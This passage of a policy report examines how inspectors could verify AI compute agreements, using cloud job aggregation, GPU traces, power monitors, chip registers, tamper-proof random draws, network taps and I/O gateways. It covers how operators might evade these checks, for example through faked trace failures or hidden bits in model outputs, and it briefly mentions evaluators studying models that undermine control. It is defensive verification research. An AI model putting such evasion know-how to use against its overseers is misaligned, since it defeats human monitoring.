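- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
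- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants a new model within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Their method first labels each job. A job counts as possible training if its total computation, computation per second, or traffic between servers is large. Because several smaller jobs could together exceed the legal threshold, they suggest setting the limit on total computation at 10^24 operations when that threshold is 10^26.

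A second procedure adds up each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run side by side and exchange enough data, and mixtures of the two. If the combined computation or speed exceeds a limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection. The speed limit assumes that a job taking more than three years would finish too late to matter. To do 10^26 FLOP in three years, a developer needs about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s running at full speed.

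Splitting a run into stages does not defeat this procedure, because the total stays the same. The procedure would also correct a mistake in the V100 experiment, where short pauses made the monitoring program count one run as four jobs. Adding the four together would restore the right total.

The procedure produces false alarms by design. Five unrelated training runs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP by one customer add up to 10^26, which would put the customer on the list even if it had broken no rule. A large inference service could also count as possible training because of its size. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few customers to be large enough to need inspection, and they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary visit.

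Traces could help identify the innocent cases. If one job continues another, the two will normally have the same layers and matrix sizes, so their traces will look alike. The traces of five unrelated models would usually differ. A match would only be a reason to ask questions, because companies often train several copies of the same design in separate experiments.

Seferis and Fist have not tested the method on real jobs, and their case rests on the five assumptions. They identify one situation in which it fails, when jobs train almost independently, exchange very little data, and combine their results at the end. Small experiments have cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, and Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be detectable at the largest scale. If developers learned to train large models with almost no such traffic, the cloud companies would lose the evidence that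 connects side-by-side jobs.

### Matching a trace to a declaration

If the operator has to declare its training runs, the declaration could list each run's chips, dates, typical step time and main matrix sizes. A training trace from a chip that should have been running inference would then be suspicious even if the run were small. A trace has to match a declared run on these details, because otherwise an operator with one declared run could claim that every training trace came from it.

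Kimpson's monitor automates this comparison using the electric current drawn by one H200. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds. The test used one small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared scientific and other non-AI work. If the agreement requires operators to declare training but not other work, all those alarms are false alarms.

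The recordings of declared work can also be faulty. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When a little training got into the recordings, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on honest work. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later run some known training to check that the monitor responds. That training should resemble the kind an operator would hide, because in some cases the faulty monitor still detected ordinary training.

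*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector store fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center. If a trace later looked suspicious, the operator could support its declaration by showing that the declared work accounts for that traffic.

### From a reading to a site visit

Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, and Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which starts an inquiry and does not by itself establish a violation. An inspector of GPUs could proceed in four stages, each more intrusive than the last:

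1. **Cheap reading.** Software checks the counters or power draw of a random GPU for about 30 seconds.
2. **Trace.** If the reading suggests training, the inspector immediately traces that GPU and others that seem to be working with it, all at the same moment.
3. **Questions.** If the traces show training that the agreement appears to forbid, the inspector asks the operator to explain. The operator might produce job records, a missing declaration or evidence of an honest mistake.
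4. **Site visit.** If the explanation does not hold up, inspectors go to the data center to identify the chips, examine stored records or watch the operator rerun the job.

The inspector should collect traces before questioning the operator, because an operator that knew about the suspicion could stop the run and delete its records. The inspector should also trace some GPUs at random, whatever the readings show. Otherwise, a run disguised well enough to pass the first reading would never be traced.

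The first two stages have to be automatic, because a large fleet could finish a forbidden run within days.

The last stage could follow the chemical weapons treaty, which lets member countries ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this right and proposes the same one for data centers suspected of exceeding a compute limit. Scher and Thiergart note that rerunning part of an operator's work during an inspection could be quite invasive, while using security cameras could be much less so.

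An honest operator bears most of the burden of a false alarm, and that burden grows sharply from stage to stage. In the earlier example, a trace took 37 GPU-hours on average. Tracing all 220 false alarms in a year would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 0.001% of what a fleet of 100,000 GPUs provides in that time. Stopping a 20,000-GPU job for one day to look into a single alarm would lose 480,000 GPU-hours, about 60 times as much. An agreement should therefore let a job continue during the first three stages, unless it could finish before the inquiry does.

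The operator's staff would also have to answer questions, and a visit might expose secrets unrelated to the alarm. These burdens fall mostly on the operator, so the inspector has a reason to set the alarm threshold low. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would not want to accuse its own customers.

The agreement could make the inspecting body pay for lost computing time whenever an operator's explanation turned out to be true. It could also limit the number of site visits per year, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do in their test-ban talks. A limit would protect honest operators, but an operator could use it up by deliberately provoking false alarms. Visits that followed a confirmed trace should therefore not count toward it.

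## Handing the profiler to an outside inspector

Google's and Meta's profilers rely on a complete list of machines, random sampling, software that reports accurately, and readable function names. Each company supplies all of these itself and has no reason to doubt them. An inspector needs either a way to check each one or someone other than the operator to control it.

### The machine list

An inspector who picked chips from the operator's own database, as Google's collector does, could never sample a chip the operator had left out. The inspecting body should therefore keep its own register of the serial number and location of every chip the agreement covers.

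Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could start a register of chips. Operators would report their chips, inspectors would visit the data centers to count them, and security cameras would then show whether anyone removed any. New chips could enter the register at the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow and operators can link several sites into one training run. This linking means that even sites with only about 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

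A chip's reply times could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it messages and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but an operator who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. The method therefore probably needs better protection against tampering, through either new chips or a second processor beside each existing one. Counting chips by hand needs no new hardware, so inspectors could start immediately.

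Inspectors should check the register in both directions, by looking in the racks for a sample of registered chips to see whether any have left, and by looking up a sample of chips from the racks to see whether any are missing from the register. If 1% of the chips were unregistered, 300 random checks in the racks would find at least one 95% of the time. In a fleet of 100,000, that 1% would be 1,000 chips, which could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about four months. If only 0.1% were unregistered, finding one with the same confidence would take 3,000 checks, but those 100 chips would need more than three years for the same run.

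### The random draw

An operator who chose the chips would avoid the hidden run. An inspector who chose them freely could aim at the projects it most wanted to spy on, and the operator could not prove it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a "coin flip" that neither side can steer. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and a device then combines the two. The paper uses this to put random values into network traffic. To choose chips, the parties would have to change the order of the steps, because the operator must not learn the result before the trace request arrives:

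1. The inspector picks a secret number, say 58,911, adds some random digits to prevent guessing, and sends the operator a hash of the result.
2. The operator replies with a number of its own, say 71,204.
3. The inspector adds the two numbers to get 130,115 and keeps the last five digits. The register numbers its 100,000 chips from 0 to 99,999, so the draw falls on chip 30,115.
4. The inspector requests a trace from that chip.
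5. Afterwards, the inspector reveals 58,911 and the random digits, and the operator checks them against the hash.

If either side picks its number at random, the choice of chip is random too. The parties can draw the time of the trace in the same way. The operator should also count the draws, because an inspector who secretly discarded draws they didn't like could still steer the inspection.

The operator still learns the target when the request arrives, so this draw would work best with a recorder that always keeps the last few seconds of activity, like Google's for TPUs.

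### Software and function names

An operator who controls a machine could alter whatever the machine reports. The inspecting body could supply the profiling software and let the operator read its code, which would reassure the operator that the software wasn't stealing secrets but wouldn't prove that the reports were true. The inspector needs evidence from outside the machine to prove that, such as measurements from the current probes that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a GPU's power cables.

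The operator also controls the names in a trace, because programmers choose what to call their kernels. An agreement could require the operator to register a hash of every kernel in its declared software. The inspector could independently compute the hashes of the chip maker's standard kernels. A trace would then show how much of the GPU's time went to registered kernels, even if the inspector didn't know what some of them did.

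Honest operators write new kernels all the time, so a strict ban on unregistered ones would stop ordinary research. A better rule might let the operator register a new kernel within a few days and explain any long stretch of unregistered work. The inspector should also judge each trace by the order, length and repetition of its kernels, since an operator can change kernel names much more freely.

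### When a trace request fails

A company profiling its own fleet can ignore a failed request and use the next one instead, but an outside inspector can't, because the failures could conceal a training run. If an operator with 100,000 chips hides a 10^25 FLOP run over 90 days, the run uses about 116,000 of the fleet's 9 million chip-days, or 1.3%. If 2% of profiling requests fail, the failures represent 180,000 chip-days, so they could include the whole run.

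At two requests a day, the inspector would send 180 in 90 days, and about two would land on the run. If those two failed, they would add to the three or four that fail for ordinary reasons, and every trace returned would be clean.

To be safe, the inspector has to assume that any failed request might have landed on a forbidden run. In an earlier example, 1,000 clean traces over 90 days put an upper limit on forbidden training of 0.3% of chip-time, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If 20 of those requests had failed, the limit would rise about tenfold, to about 2.9%, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

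An inspector could not simply stop profiling after too many errors, as Google's collector does, because a cheating operator could cause them deliberately. But a profiler that really is crashing jobs has to stop, so the agreement needs a limit on pauses. The limit matters because this fleet, at full capacity, could finish a 10^25 run in 28 hours.

Scher and Thiergart suggest an accounting test that would cover both problems. A data center would have to show that it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. Failed requests, pauses and time when chips are away for repair would all count as unverified. A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on these chips.

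Four rules would make failures less useful to a cheating operator:

- **No replacements.** The inspector records every failure and does not simply draw another chip.
- **Retries at random moments.** The inspector tries the same chip again within the hour. If 2% of requests fail independently, three failures in a row happen about once in 125,000 draws.
- **Successful retries don't erase failures.** The operator might have changed the job in between, so the first failure still counts.
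- **Chips that keep failing go out of service.** After three failures, the operator switches the chip off until it answers or an inspector has examined it. An honest operator can put in a spare.

The agreement also needs a limit on the total number of failures. The table assumes 1,000 requests in 90 days and a hidden 10^25 run that never responds. Exceeding the limit would lead to questions and possibly a site visit.

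| Requests that fail for ordinary reasons | Average failures without a hidden run | Average failures with one | Most failures allowed | Chance an honest operator passes the limit | Chance the hidden run does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 15 | 6 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 10 | 23 | 16 | 3% | 91% |
| 2% | 20 | 33 | 25 | 11% | 90% |

If the profiler has a 2% failure rate, the inspector would wrongly question an honest operator about once in nine periods. At 0.2%, this would happen about once in 50 years. Making the profiler more reliable therefore helps the inspector more than taking extra traces does.

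Broken hardware should cause few trace requests to fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 48 a day on 100,000 GPUs. If each failure took one GPU out of use for a day, about 0.05% of requests would land on a broken GPU. Most other failures would come from software, such as a crashed daemon or a second profiler on the same chip, and the two sides could find and fix these in a trial. Nobody appears to have published failure rates for trace requests across a large fleet.

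An agreement also has to say what a failure means. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make refusal itself a violation. Cankaya warns that if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters them, but if inspectors treat every bug as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, whose steps always end in a finding of either error or intent.

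### Watching the network instead

Some researchers want to collect evidence without relying on the operator's machines to report it. Cankaya's system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes using network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. Each tap would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the traffic itself. As with Shavit's weight snapshots, the hashes stop the operator from changing the record later.

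Weeks later, the inspector could pick hashes at random and ask for the traffic behind them. The operator would bring it to a secure room inside the data center. Computers there would check it against the hashes, redo the computation that the operator says produced it, and report whether the rules allowed it. If the operator cannot produce a record, it fails the check. A failed request for a live trace is less conclusive, because the failure may be nobody's fault.

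Another advantage of stored records over live traces is that analysts can re-examine them later with better software, so a cheating operator has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

The design suits inference better than training. During inference, a tap on the link to the outside world would record the questions that reach a model and the answers it sends back. The GPUs in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, so inspectors would have to put the taps around the whole cluster or on the much faster links inside it, where Cankaya thinks they could probably record only a random part of the traffic.

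Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that is ready within weeks or months. The overview is a working draft that asks readers to point out its mistakes. It assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the data center continuously.

Cryptography might one day replace the secure room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a computation ran as declared without revealing the data. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, one GPU takes about 803 seconds to produce a proof. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could check about 11,000 user requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95% sure that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance.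 These figures are for inference, not training.

### Fingerprinting what leaves the data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for a gateway on the links between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic, overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

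The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the finished model out unnoticed. It would not detect a hidden training run directly. An operator could still use the model inside the data center and send out only short results, and the paper leaves that case to other kinds of monitoring.

The largest remaining leak is the text that permitted models write. Small random differences in that text could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs writing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the operator made its models' outputs exactly repeatable, inspectors could rerun the models to check the outputs, which would close most of this leak.

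Faked hardware failures matter much less as a way to send messages than as a way to evade live traces. An operator could send a message by choosing when a reply breaks off, but each break carries at most 13 bits, so 96 failures a day would carry about 1,000 bits. The same 96 failures could hide 96 hits from a profiler.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

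### Timing a GPU's answers

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a method for cases where the inspector can trust neither the machine nor the GPU. The inspector sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If another job is running on the same GPU, it competes for resources and delays the answer.

Three of the puzzles keep the GPU calculating: a search for a number whose hash meets a condition, a chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order, and large matrix multiplications. The remaining test fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At random moments, the inspector then asks a question that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there.

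The tests ran on two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the H100, with language models running alongside. Larger language models generally delayed the answers more. In the memory test, the H100 held 60 GB of random data, and its answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when that data was in the host's memory instead. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much space that it pushed some of the data out, which was detectable from the delay.

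The calculating puzzles run continuously, use a lot of power and slow the GPU's other work. The memory test hardly slows anything, but it takes up 60 GB, three-quarters of the H100's memory, which leaves too little room for many useful jobs.

These measurements show that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training. They would be most useful for checking chips that the operator reports as idle, since an idle chip should respond at full speed. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that an identical GPU elsewhere could respond in place of the tested one, so an inspector might have to challenge many idle GPUs at once. They have not yet measured how often the method gives a wrong result.

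### How the methods compare

| Method | What the inspector has to trust or guard | State in 2026 | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traces | The operator's machines | Companies use them daily on their own fleets | About 0.003% to 0.5% of chip-time in the earlier examples | Training on any registered chip while the trace runs |
| Taps and a secure room (Cankaya) | Cables, building and evaluation room | Working draft | Goal of under 10% of hardware cost, ideally under 1% | Past and present work, mainly inference |
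| Gateway (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*) | Every other way out of the building | Detailed design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration | Results leaving the data center |
| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | The timing, and that no other GPU answers | Laboratory tests on two GPU models | Slower work, or most of a GPU's memory | Whether a GPU is busy |

Live tracing is the only one of these that works at scale today, but it also depends most on the operator's honesty. An inspector could start with it and add other evidence as equipment becomes available. Power meters would be an obvious early addition, because inspectors can attach them without changing the operator's software.

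Inspectors can also get evidence from people, which requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs and interviews among their six layers of verification and consider them the most readily available. A large operator that falsified its traces would probably need help from the engineers who run the profiler, and inspectors could interview those engineers in private. How well this works depends on how many people know about the falsification and how loyal they are to the operator.

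### What a trace gives away

A trace shows much of how a company trains its models, even though it contains no weights. Repeated groups of kernels show the number of layers, and matrix sizes show how wide each layer is. The exchanges between GPUs show how the engineers divided the model. An analyst can also work out how efficient the software is. The GPU in the previous section's example did 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 30% of the peak speed of a chip that can do 10^15.

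Competitors would like to know all of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish.

Statistical summaries like Tencent's reveal less than full traces, but perhaps not much less. If a job runs 15 steps a minute, and its summary shows 1,200 runs a minute of a kernel that each layer uses once per step, an inspector can work out that the model has 80 layers. The operator could hide such details by removing kernel names and rounding the counts, but that would also remove evidence that the GPU is training, and summaries already lack the order of the kernels.

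Analyzing the trace on site protects more, because the trace would stay in a secure room in the data center and only a verdict would leave. If the verdict is yes or no, each trace reveals one bit. At 33 traces a day, that is about 12,000 bits a year, or 1.5 KB. By comparison, one GPU's kernel records for a single step of a Tencent job take up about 10 MB.

Nuclear inspectors have used similar equipment. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that runs jointly developed software on simple hardware to analyze radiation readings from warheads. Inspectors see only whether the warhead passed.

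Each side has to trust the computer in the room. Cankaya would use at least three computers, chosen by the operator, the inspector and a third party, and would release a result only if their results match. A rigged computer could still leak one bit each time it gave a different result, so the inspection agreement should limit the number of mismatches. Cankaya's room needs AI chips to rerun the operator's work, but an ordinary computer could probably classify traces, so a room for traces would be much cheaper.

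A yes-or-no verdict is hard to review if someone disputes it. The operator could keep the full trace and give the inspector a hash of it, so that both sides could later open the original in the same room and check it against the hash. For a rule with a size threshold, the computers in the room could combine traces from many GPUs and report only whether the run exceeds it.

### Who has inside access in late 2026

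AI companies have started to let outsiders work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

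A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception.

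OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot program appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but argues that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

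These evaluators mostly study models and safety practices, and none of the arrangements appears to include random GPU traces. Access is also voluntary. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has social ties to AI companies and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. A treaty inspector would need rights that the operator cannot withdraw and a sample that the operator does not choose.

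METR's first results show how confidentiality can limit what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. An inspector would need at least the right to publish the numbers of requests, failures and unexplained traces.

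Arms control inspectors have usually worked for governments. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification arrangements. Of the 61 that came from two-country agreements, 58 had the countries inspect each other. International bodies ran 21% of all the arrangements but carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which are prompted by a suspicion. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while countries build an international body.

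An outside inspection body would struggle to hire people who can interpret GPU traces. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Embedded evaluators could still test the method before any treaty exists. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs based on voluntary company commitments. A company could let a team already in its offices draw 20 random chips a week, request traces and analyze them on site. After a year, the team would have made about 1,000 requests, enough to show whether ordinary failures affect closer to 0.2% or 2% of them.
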